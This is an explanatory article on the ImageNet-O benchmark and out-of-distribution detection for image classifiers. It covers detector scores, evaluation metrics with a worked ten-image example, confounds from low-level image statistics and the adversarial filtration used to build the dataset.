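# ImageNet-O and the construction of hard out-of-distribution benchmarks

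## Out-of-distribution detection and how it is scored

ImageNet-O is a collection of 2,000 photographs for testing how an image classifier responds to objects from classes it was not trained on. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the collection and opens its account of it with two of the photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, classified one labelled "photosphere" (the visible surface of a star) as a jellyfish and one labelled "verdigris" (the green crust on weathered copper) as a jigsaw puzzle, each with 99% confidence. Neither photosphere nor verdigris is among the 1,000 classes in the network's training data, so any class it chose would have been wrong, and the useful output would have been low confidence in all of them.

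Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of separating OOD images from those a classifier can correctly name. Here, an OOD image is one that shows no object of any training class. In-distribution (ID) images belong to the training classes and are similar in kind to the training images. A detector scores each image for how likely it is to be OOD, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A medical system with a good detector could pass an unfamiliar scan to a doctor instead of issuing a diagnosis.

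*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers about 40 methods, formally defines a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. A photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals, because cars and their labels never occur in the animal data. Nobody can compute these probabilities for real photographs, so benchmark builders use class labels to decide what counts as OOD.

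### ImageNet's labels and two kinds of shift

The labels for ImageNet-O come from the ImageNet family of datasets. Most classifiers in this literature are trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). Its parent collection, ImageNet-21K, has roughly 21,000 classes and 14 million images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* calls the parent collection ImageNet-22K when it describes the source of the ImageNet-O photographs.

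Both datasets take their class names from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Jellyfish, for example, are listed under invertebrates, which are listed under animals. Each entry has an identifier. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists jellyfish as n01910747, among the 200 ImageNet-1K classes used as the in-distribution classes in the ImageNet-O test.

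The hierarchy lets researchers exclude related classes in bulk. Zhang and colleagues used it to remove 203 classes from a pool of 800 because they were too close to the classes of another dataset. But ImageNet-21K has labels at several levels of generality, so a class outside the 1,000 can be the parent of one of them. A photograph labeled "dog" may well show a breed that the classifier learned.

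Semantic shift is a change in the classes that appear. For example, ImageNet-1K includes triceratops, and ImageNet-O includes *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks similar but is a different class. Covariate shift is a change in how images look while their classes stay the same. For example, a classifier should still recognize a dog in a blurry photograph. ImageNet-O is meant to isolate semantic shift. Its companion dataset, ImageNet-A, contains difficult photographs of classes that the classifier was trained on.

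Detectors respond to both kinds of shift. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ID side of their ImageNet-1K test, so detectors had to accept them. Most detectors' scores fell by more than ten percentage points on the harder OOD datasets. A detector that flags unfamiliar-looking pictures can therefore do well on a test whose OOD images look different, whatever objects they show.

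### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means a better match with that class. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier with three classes might give an image logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, which necessarily sum to one. The total includes only the known classes, so no probability is reserved for "none of these". Even an image of something else entirely has its full 100% divided among the known classes.

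The division also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. An image with logits 0, −3 and −4 matches every class worse than the image above, yet its probabilities are also 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest detector based on these probabilities. It uses the largest one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the measure of confidence and treats images with a low MSP as likely OOD. The anomaly score for ImageNet-O is −MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that the MSP is a poor direct measure of confidence. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a modest lead for one logit becomes a probability close to 1, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. Even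 so, a randomly chosen digit had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A badly inflated MSP can still be useful for detection because a detector only needs to rank the images.

The 2016 paper also set the pattern for later tests. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposed existing public datasets to replace the low-quality or proprietary test data of earlier work. The survey still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat.

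### Five other detectors

The other detectors that matter for ImageNet-O also work on an already trained classifier. Two of them use the logits directly.

MaxLogit takes the largest logit before the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because ImageNet-1K has many classes that look alike. A clear photograph of a dog can have its probability split among several breeds, which lowers its MSP even though the photograph shows nothing unfamiliar. In the two three-class examples above, MaxLogit is 5 for one image and 0 for the other, whereas MSP did not distinguish them.

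Energy combines all the logits into one number, E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and a higher energy marks an image as more likely OOD. (The general formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) The two example images have energies of about −5.07 and −0.07. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. ID images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so much of the useful signal cancels in the sum. The paper compares a photograph from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small images, with a house number from the SVHN dataset. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The score remains in use, and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the same formula.

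Feature-based detectors use the vector of numbers from which the network computes its logits. In a ResNet-50 this vector has 2,048 entries, so reducing it to 1,000 logits necessarily loses information. A change in the features that leaves every logit unchanged can still indicate that the image is unusual.

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) estimate one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, so a deviation counts more in directions where training images vary little. The original method could also combine several layers of the network. Later papers often use the same name for a version that uses only the last layer of features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) did this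 in *ViM* and found that adding earlier layers made the detector much worse on one of their ImageNet networks.

Wang and colleagues define the other two feature-based scores. Residual finds the directions in which the features of training images vary most (1,000 directions for a feature vector as long as ResNet-50's) and measures the length of the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside the space they span. It does not take into account which class the image resembles. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, rescales this residual to the typical size of a top logit, appends it to the real logits as the logit of an extra class, and uses that class's softmax probability as the OOD score. ViM ranks images in the same order as α × residual + energy, where α is the rescaling factor, so it combines a feature-based score with a logit-based one.

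Names vary between papers. In OpenOOD v1.5, MaxLogit appears as MLS, Energy as EBO and Mahalanobis as MDS.

### Three metrics on ten images

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. The original test used 2,000 ImageNet-O photographs and 10,000 ID images, so a detector that accepted every image as ID would be right 83% of the time. Researchers report three other metrics instead. All three can be computed for a made-up set of ten images, six ID and four OOD. The table lists these images from lowest to highest MSP, the order in which a detector would flag them as the threshold rises.

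| MSP | Truth | OOD images among those flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | OOD | 1 of 1 |
| 0.42 | ID | 1 of 2 |
| 0.48 | OOD | 2 of 3 |
| 0.57 | ID | 2 of 4 |
| 0.66 | ID | 2 of 5 |
| 0.74 | ID | 2 of 6 |
| 0.83 | OOD | 3 of 7 |
| 0.90 | ID | 3 of 8 |
| 0.96 | OOD | 4 of 9 |
| 0.99 | ID | 4 of 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random ID image as more familiar than a random OOD image. Six ID and four OOD images make 24 pairs. The OOD image at 0.31 has a lower MSP than all six ID images, the one at 0.48 is lower than five, the one at 0.83 is lower than two and the one at 0.96 is lower than one. The detector therefore ranks 14 of the 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 58.3%, while guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which 50% to 60% is a fail and above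 90% is excellent.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of OOD images. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 76.0% for MSP on their harder OOD datasets and 85.2% on their easier ones. ASH, the best detector of its kind in their comparison, reached 78.2% on the harder datasets and 95.7% on the easier ones. Seven years of work on detectors had raised the average AUROC by about ten points on the easier datasets but only two on the harder ones, which is a good argument for building hard benchmarks.

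AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall as the detector flags more images. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of all OOD images that are flagged. The usual stepwise calculation averages the precision at each row where a new OOD image appears. Here those values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/7 and 4/9, which give an AUPR of 63.5%. The chance level is 40%, the share of OOD images in the set, because a detector that orders images at random has about that precision wherever it stops.

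FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. With only six ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all six, which puts the threshold at 0.42. Three of the four OOD images score above it, so FPR95 is 75%. A detector that guesses at random would accept OOD and ID images at the same rate, so its FPR95 would be 95%.

Different metrics can rank the same detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against SVHN, Energy had a better FPR95 than MSP (35.6% against 48.5%) but a slightly worse AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%). AUROC averages over every threshold, while FPR95 measures performance at one strict threshold, so a detector can improve at that threshold and get worse at others.

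### Why chance is 16.67% on ImageNet-O

AUPR depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images as well as on the detector. Suppose the toy set held five copies of each ID image, so that it had 30 ID images instead of six. The detector's scores would not change, and AUROC would still be 58.3% and FPR95 75%. AUPR would drop from 63.5% to 38.9%, because every threshold would flag five times as many ID images by mistake. The chance level would also drop, from 40% to 11.8%.

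In the original ImageNet-O protocol, the ID side consists of the validation images for 200 of the 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these classes to span most of ImageNet-1K's broad categories. At 50 images each they come to 10,000. The OOD share of the test, and so the chance level for AUPR, is

2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) also uses one OOD image for every five ID images in all its experiments. This ratio is a convention, and nothing suggests that unfamiliar objects make up a sixth of what a deployed classifier receives.

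If the test uses all 50,000 validation images, the chance level is 2,000 / 52,000, or about 3.8%. An AUPR of 20% would then be about five times chance, whereas under the original protocol it is barely above chance. AUPR figures from the two protocols are therefore not directly comparable.

AUROC does not depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images, but it still depends on which ID images are used. Wang and colleagues draw theirs from the full ImageNet validation set rather than from only 200 classes. The full set includes many near-identical breeds and species, and MSP tends to be low for these ID images too, so their AUROC figures for MSP probably reflect a somewhat harder test than the 200-class one.

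### Which class is positive

The meanings of "precision", "recall" and "false positive" depend on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and OpenOOD v1.5 treat OOD images as positive, since those are what a detector is meant to find, while Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat ID images as positive.

AUPR depends on which class is treated as positive, while AUROC does not. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported AUPR both ways, with the chance level beside each. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, their AUPR was 89% with ID as positive, where chance was 33%, and 97% with OOD as positive, where chance was 67%. On the ten-image set, making ID the positive class raises AUPR from 63.5% to 71.9% but raises chance from 40% to 60%, so the higher AUPR is closer to chance.

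The choice of positive class changes what FPR95 measures. Liu and colleagues use the definition above, the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* treats OOD images as the positives, so its metric is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches a given percentage of OOD images. To catch 95% of the four OOD images in the table, a detector has to flag every image with an MSP of 0.96 or lower, including five of the six ID images. FPR95 is then 83.3% instead of 75% for the same ten images and scores.

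## Choosing source images so that low-level statistics do not give the answer away

If all the OOD images in a test came from a collection with smoother surfaces than the ID images, a detector that measures smoothness could score close to 100% without recognizing any objects. The same detector would fail to flag an unfamiliar animal photographed in the same way as the familiar ones. A test for unfamiliar objects therefore needs OOD images that differ from the ID images only in the objects they show.

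Early tests did not control for low-level statistics. The 2016 paper that proposed MSP used Gaussian noise and photographs of scenes as OOD data for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet classifiers, researchers borrowed the Describable Textures Dataset (close-ups of patterned surfaces) and Places365 (a collection of scenes), and added synthetic blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues object that these images come from wholly different processes than ImageNet's, and that local image statistics alone are enough to identify some of them as anomalous. Noise and blobs resemble no photograph, and a texture close-up often shows a pattern without a whole object. Places365 at least contains ordinary photographs, but they show whole scenes, whereas ImageNet's tend to be clear close-ups of objects.

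### Detection from pixel values alone

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, showed that a very simple detector can do well on such tests. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one color channel at a time, and scored each test image by its likelihood under that mixture. This model cannot represent the shape of an object. They tested it on five OOD test sets then commonly used with CIFAR-10 and measured average precision, the stepwise form of AUPR.

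The baseline reached 99.8% on resized scenes from the LSUN dataset and 99.2% on scenes from iSUN. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small object photographs, it reached 99.0% with resized images and 96.8% with cropped ones. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, chance would be 50%. The baseline compared well with recently published detectors on these four sets. It did badly only on cropped LSUN scenes, at 58.1%. Most of those crops were patches of nearly uniform color and texture, and a threshold on edge strength raised the figure to about 87.5%.

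The same baseline barely beat chance when the ID and OOD images came from one dataset. Ahmed and Courville held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn as OOD and used the other nine as ID. The baseline's average precision over the ten rounds was 11.2%, compared with 10% for a random ranking. MSP, applied to classifiers trained on the nine remaining classes, averaged 34.9%. This score is modest, but it must come from something other than the pixel statistics that gave 99% on the older tests.

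Ahmed and Courville argue that a system should tolerate covariate shift, such as a different camera or compression setting, and flag only semantic shift. The older benchmarks mixed the two. Whether a shift is semantic depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognize the bed.

Ahmed and Courville recommended leaving out classes as the default test, and they built harder versions from ImageNet-1K by leaving out one of several similar classes. With one of 12 hound breeds missing, MSP averaged 23.9% against a chance level of 8.3%. With one of nine snakes missing, it averaged 18.6% against 11.1%. Some visual cues remain even in these tests. Ringneck snakes are small, so people usually photograph them in their hands, and most pictures of race cars show a racetrack. Ahmed and Courville therefore advised repeating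 the test with many different missing classes, because a single fixed set might favor a detector that exploits such cues.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite this critique in their case for ImageNet-O, but they adopted only part of the remedy. ImageNet-O is a single fixed collection, so it carries the risk that Ahmed and Courville described, but it takes far less computation to use. Anyone can run it on an existing ImageNet-1K classifier, while the leave-one-out test requires training a new classifier for every class left out.

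### Resizing artifacts in two standard test sets

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found a more mundane cue. Two of the most popular OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 classifiers consisted of LSUN and ImageNet photographs that an earlier team had shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. A faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in them. To find out how much this mattered, Tack and colleagues scored each image by its total variation, which adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixel values:

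TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all neighboring pairs i, j

The anomaly score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average for the training images. It involves no neural network.

They then made new versions of both test sets with a standard resizing function. Each new set contains 10,000 freshly sampled photographs, so the old and new versions differ in their pictures as well as their resizing. The table gives AUROC on both versions for the smoothness score and for three detectors based on a small ResNet. The rotation detector and CSI, the paper's own method, were trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels, while MSP used an ordinary classifier.

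| OOD test set | Smoothness score | Rotation detector | CSI | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7% | 89.2% | 97.5% | 90.7% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5% | 90.5% | 97.6% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | 83.2% | 93.3% | 87.4% |

The smoothness score matched or beat the rotation detector on the original sets but fell to about chance on the corrected ones. On LSUN, the correction lowered the rotation detector's score by 11.5 points and MSP's by only 3.2. On ImageNet, the rotation detector led MSP by 2.2 points before the correction and trailed it by 4.2 points afterward. Such artifacts can therefore change which method appears to be better, as well as inflate the scores.

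The earlier pixel baseline scored 99.8% on resized LSUN and 58.1% on cropped LSUN, although both sets show scenes from the same source. Resizing noise probably explains some of that gap. It cannot explain all of the baseline's high scores, because the baseline also did very well on the cropped version of Tiny ImageNet.

Some classes in the same material also overlapped with CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville had pointed out that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Tack and colleagues built their corrected ImageNet set from a 30-class subset and left out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as "airliner" and "ambulance".

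### Generative models that prefer house numbers

Low-level statistics can also make a detector fail. The generative models used for OOD detection assign a likelihood to any image, and training raises the likelihood of the training images. A low likelihood therefore seems a natural sign of an OOD image, and using it for detection requires no class labels.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea by training a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then giving it house-number images from SVHN. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode one color value of one pixel, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The training photographs averaged 3.39 bits, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, and the house-number images 2.39. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, so the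 average house-number image needed about 3,300 fewer bits than the average unseen CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models hardly changed the result. A Glow model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN than to ImageNet itself. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

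Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by comparing means and variances. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less, so in their phrase it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In one dimension, if the model is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average log-likelihood of data centered on 0 is minus half their variance, apart from a constant. Data with standard deviation 1 average −0.5 and data with standard deviation 0.5 average −0.125, so the narrower data are more likely even though the model fits the wider data exactly. If the model is fitted to the narrower data instead, the wider data average −2 and the narrower data −0.5, which explains why the effect is one-sided.

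For a restricted version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula for the average log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10:

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each color channel. The α terms depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution on which Glow builds. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. It relies on a rough approximation and assumes that the two datasets have equal means. But it correctly predicted that reducing the variance of an image's pixels, by pulling them toward middle gray, would raise the likelihood of both datasets.

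Two later papers proposed other explanations and used them to correct the score. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure to backgrounds. They came to the problem from DNA, where a model of known bacteria gave likelihoods that depended heavily on the proportion of two of the four bases in a sequence. In images, they treat each picture as a background part and a semantic part that are independent of each other:

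p(x) = p × p(semantic part)

An image's background can dominate the likelihood a model assigns to it. When a model trained on small pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels.

The correction uses a second model, trained on copies of the training images with randomly chosen pixels changed. This noise destroys the objects but preserves the general statistics of the background. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first model's should therefore cancel the background term. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised AUROC from 9.5% to 93.1%.

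Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, link likelihood to the complexity of the whole image. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until only one flat color remained, and found that likelihood rose as the image became simpler. They then estimated complexity by the size of an image after lossless compression, as in a PNG file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so file size alone would have worked about as well as likelihood for detecting out-of-distribution images.

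Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the number of bits that the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

With this correction, an image of a house number is no longer scored as in-distribution merely because it is simple. The table shows AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction. Serrà and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images as the in-distribution set, so the last row compares CIFAR-10 with itself and should be close to 50%.

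| OOD dataset | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

An AUROC of 8.3% means that simple statistics separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 very well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give 91.7%. The correction uses this difference well, but it helps much less with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which, like CIFAR-10, contain small object photographs. With PixelCNN++, it makes Tiny ImageNet harder to detect. These two datasets matter more to a benchmark builder than SVHN because they are closer to a test in which only the classes change.

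Later work has qualified both corrections. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets each as a comparison between a model of ID images and a stand-in model for the unknown OOD images, and on this reading each correction contains a guess about what OOD images look like. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the gain from the background correction equals the average log-likelihood of OOD images under the background model minus the average for ID images. The gain can be negative, and it is zero when ID and OOD images have equally likely backgrounds, which is what a benchmark builder tries to achieve by using a matched source. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) objects that, in practice, a user must first identify the background statistics and then train a model of them.

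*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects newer diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. The paper proposes a corrected likelihood ratio for them too.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) gave a different account in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a distribution's highest-density points can be quite unlike the points it usually produces. A flat gray image may have a very high likelihood under a model that would almost never generate one. Their test therefore checks whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data rather than whether it is high, and it detected the OOD images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

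SVHN was an awkward choice of test data. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) compared random subsets of its official training and test sets by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features. Two training subsets had an FID of 3.3, but a training subset and a test subset had an FID of 16.7. The test images appear to come from a simpler distribution, and generative models trained on SVHN gave them higher likelihoods than the training images. The 2018 experiment used the test images, so its gap of about one bit probably overstates the effect for SVHN as a whole. The same failure also occurred on clothing and digits, where SVHN was not used.

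### Where OOD images can come from

For ImageNet-1K classifiers, the main candidate sources are the rest of ImageNet, general web photographs, species photographs and synthetic images. Wang and colleagues tested detectors on examples of the first three and on the older texture set. The last column of the table gives the average residual, which is what the Residual detector measures. These values come from their experiments with BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K.

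| Source | Test set | Images | Basis of the OOD label | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Inspection of each image | 5.16 |
| Flickr | OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Inspection of each image | 5.04 |
| iNaturalist | Subset of species | 10,000 | Tag | 4.65 |
| Describable Textures | Texture | 5,160 | Tag | 8.16 |

The Residual detector did much better on the texture set, with an AUROC of 97.7%, than on OpenImage-O (80.6%) or the species set (76.8%). A large residual can reflect unfamiliar objects as well as an unfamiliar style, so these scores do not directly measure either.

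Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-21K because it has about 20,000 classes that ImageNet-1K lacks and its photographs went through the same collection process. They wanted to vary what the photographs show over a wide range of concepts without an unwanted change in how they look. The drawback is that broad labels such as "dog" can cover breeds that are in ImageNet-1K, and a photograph correctly labeled for one object may also show another.

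Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O because they thought the existing test sets were too narrow or too noisy. They started with the 125,436 test images of OpenImages, a dataset whose makers collected photographs from Flickr without a list of classes or tags to search for. Its mix of subjects is therefore closer to what people photograph.

Checking every photograph against 1,000 classes would have been impractical, so labelers considered only the ten classes that an ImageNet-1K classifier ranked most likely. They saw each class's name and its most similar ImageNet picture, then answered "yes", "no" or "difficult" to whether the photograph belonged to any of the ten. At least two labelers judged each photograph independently, and only those they agreed were OOD went into the dataset. Random quality checks followed. The 17,632 photographs that remained are about 14% of the pool.

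This procedure is stricter than trusting a tag, but it depends on the classifier's top ten predictions. If a photograph contained a known object that the classifier ranked eleventh or lower, the labelers were not prompted to look for it. The classifier probably had trouble recognizing the object in such photographs, which makes them poorly suited to testing that classifier's confidence.

**iNaturalist** is a website where people post and identify photographs of living things. Its precise species names make it easier to exclude species in ImageNet-1K than broad labels would. Wang and colleagues used a subset that relies on those names, and individual images were not inspected for other known objects. The subset also has a single theme, and Wang and colleagues warn that a detector can exploit a narrow test set. When they assigned each OOD image to its most similar ImageNet class, OpenImage-O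 covered a wider range of classes than the other three sets.

**Synthetic images** give the builder complete control but match the in-distribution images least closely. Noise contains no known object, so its OOD label is certain, but in experiments by Serrà and colleagues, likelihood alone separated it perfectly from CIFAR-10. Tack and colleagues tested subtler images made by blending CIFAR-10 photographs. Their smoothness score reached 66.2% on the blends, above chance but well below its 95.7% on the faulty LSUN set. It is also unclear whether a blend of two known classes counts as an unfamiliar object. Modern image generators could depict almost any missing class, but their output might carry traces of the generation process.

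### Matching by a shared source

The choice between these sources is mainly a trade-off between two kinds of error. A source shared with the training data keeps image style similar, but its labels overlap with the known classes. If a photograph in the OOD set shows a known object, a detector that correctly accepts it loses points. A new source avoids some of this overlap but adds covariate shift, so a detector can gain points by detecting the change in style.

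Neither choice fully removes its problem. Wang and colleagues found that many images in the scene datasets then used as OOD data were indistinguishable from ID images. They also dropped four texture categories that overlapped with ImageNet classes, as "bubbly" does with "bubble". Conversely, a new source need not look very different. The average residual of OpenImage-O is slightly smaller than that of ImageNet-O, although the comparison is confounded because Hendrycks and colleagues selected the ImageNet-O photographs for their effect on a classifier.

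For a test of semantic shift, a shared source makes the remaining problems easier to check by eye. People can find and remove photographs that contain a known object, but they may not see a difference in compression or resizing that a network can easily detect. The faulty LSUN and ImageNet sets were widely used before anyone reported their artifacts.

ImageNet-O relies entirely on this shared collection process to match the low-level statistics of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that photographs gathered in the same way would have similar statistics. They did not measure the colors, contrast or spatial frequencies of the two sets and then adjust or select images to make them agree.

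That assumption is more plausible for the parent collection as a whole than for any one class. Even within ImageNet-1K, where the classes were collected by a common process, each class has its own usual setting. Ringneck snakes often appear in people's hands, for example, and race cars on racetracks. Some ImageNet-O classes are distinctive by nature. Verdigris is green in almost any photograph, and a picture of a star's photosphere was presumably taken through a telescope. The later selection steps could also have weakened the match, since photographs chosen because a classifier is confident about them may not have the same colors and textures as the pool they came from.

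## How ImageNet-O was filtered against a ResNet-50

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only difficult photographs, and a random sample from the rest of ImageNet-21K would contain many that MSP detects easily. They therefore ran a ResNet-50 over the collection and kept photographs that it assigned to a known class with high confidence. This method, which they call adversarial filtration, selects from a pool of unmodified examples the ones that a particular model gets wrong.

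The word "adversarial" more often refers to images that an attacker has altered, usually by computing small pixel changes that make a classifier fail. Filtration changes no pixels. Basart (2021), who helped make ImageNet-O and its companion ImageNet-A, compares it to the work of an imagined "adversarial photographer", who can choose the camera's viewpoint but cannot edit the picture. The comparison comes from Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, which describes how the team built both datasets.

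### Filtration before ImageNet-O

The team traces the method to Kah Kay Sung's 1995 thesis, *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection*. Sung was training a program to find faces and needed examples of non-faces, a category too broad to sample well. Sung trained the program on a small set, ran it on pictures without faces, added its false detections to the training set and trained it again.

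Language researchers later used the same idea to build tests. SWAG, which Zellers and colleagues released in 2018, describes a situation and offers four endings. One is real, and a language model wrote the other three. Zellers and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers to spot the machine-written endings and replaced those that were easy to spot. The language model BERT soon came close to human accuracy on SWAG, so in HellaSwag (2019) they repeated the process with BERT as the filter. WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles that Sakaguchi and colleagues published the same year, uses a variant called AFLite. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discards the puzzles that they answer correctly most often.

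Like ImageNet-O, these datasets are meant to exclude examples that a model can solve with a spurious cue, such as the racetrack behind a race car.

According to Basart, the main difference is that the language datasets removed only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O keep only the hardest. His description of the language datasets fits WinoGrande better than SWAG and HellaSwag, which replaced easy wrong answers instead of dropping whole questions. Because ImageNet-O is a small and deliberately unusual part of its source collection, a score on it does not estimate how often a classifier is overconfident about unfamiliar photographs in general.

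Filtering does not remove every spurious cue from ImageNet-O. It discards photographs whose odd backgrounds lower the ResNet-50's confidence, but it can keep a photograph whose background resembles a known class, because that can raise the confidence.

### The steps for ImageNet-O

The published description of the selection is only a few sentences long. As pseudocode, it comes to this:

```
ID_classes = 200 classes chosen from ImageNet-1K

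pool = all images in ImageNet-21K
remove every image labeled with an ImageNet-1K class from pool

candidates = empty list
for each image in pool:
    confidence = largest softmax probability from ResNet-50
    if confidence is high:              # cutoff not published
        add image to candidates

ImageNet_O = 2,000 clear images selected by hand from candidates
```

The 200 ID classes heavily underrepresent animals relative to ImageNet-1K. About 400 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes are animals, including more than 100 dog breeds. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues) lists the 200 ID classes, of which only 16 are animals and none is a dog. Most of the others are foods or manufactured objects, such as doormats and syringes.

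ImageNet-A has its own list of 200 classes, 75 of them animals. The team avoided rare classes for that list, as well as classes that have changed in appearance since 2012 (such as "iPod") or that tend to overlap. Their examples of overlapping classes include honeycomb, eraser, pencil sharpener, medicine cabinet, pill bottle and Band-Aid. All six are in-distribution classes for ImageNet-O, so the team evidently did not apply the same restrictions there.

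That leaves 800 classes of ImageNet-1K unused. Basart suggests using them as training data for Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on example OOD images. The team did not try this because the method's inventors could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels.

Deleting the images with ImageNet-1K labels leaves roughly 13 million photographs. The team filtered them with ResNet-50 because it is widely used. The test therefore depends on one network's mistakes, although other classifiers also do badly on it. The team measured confidence by maximum softmax probability (MSP), so the photographs that passed the filter are by design the ones on which MSP fails as a detector.

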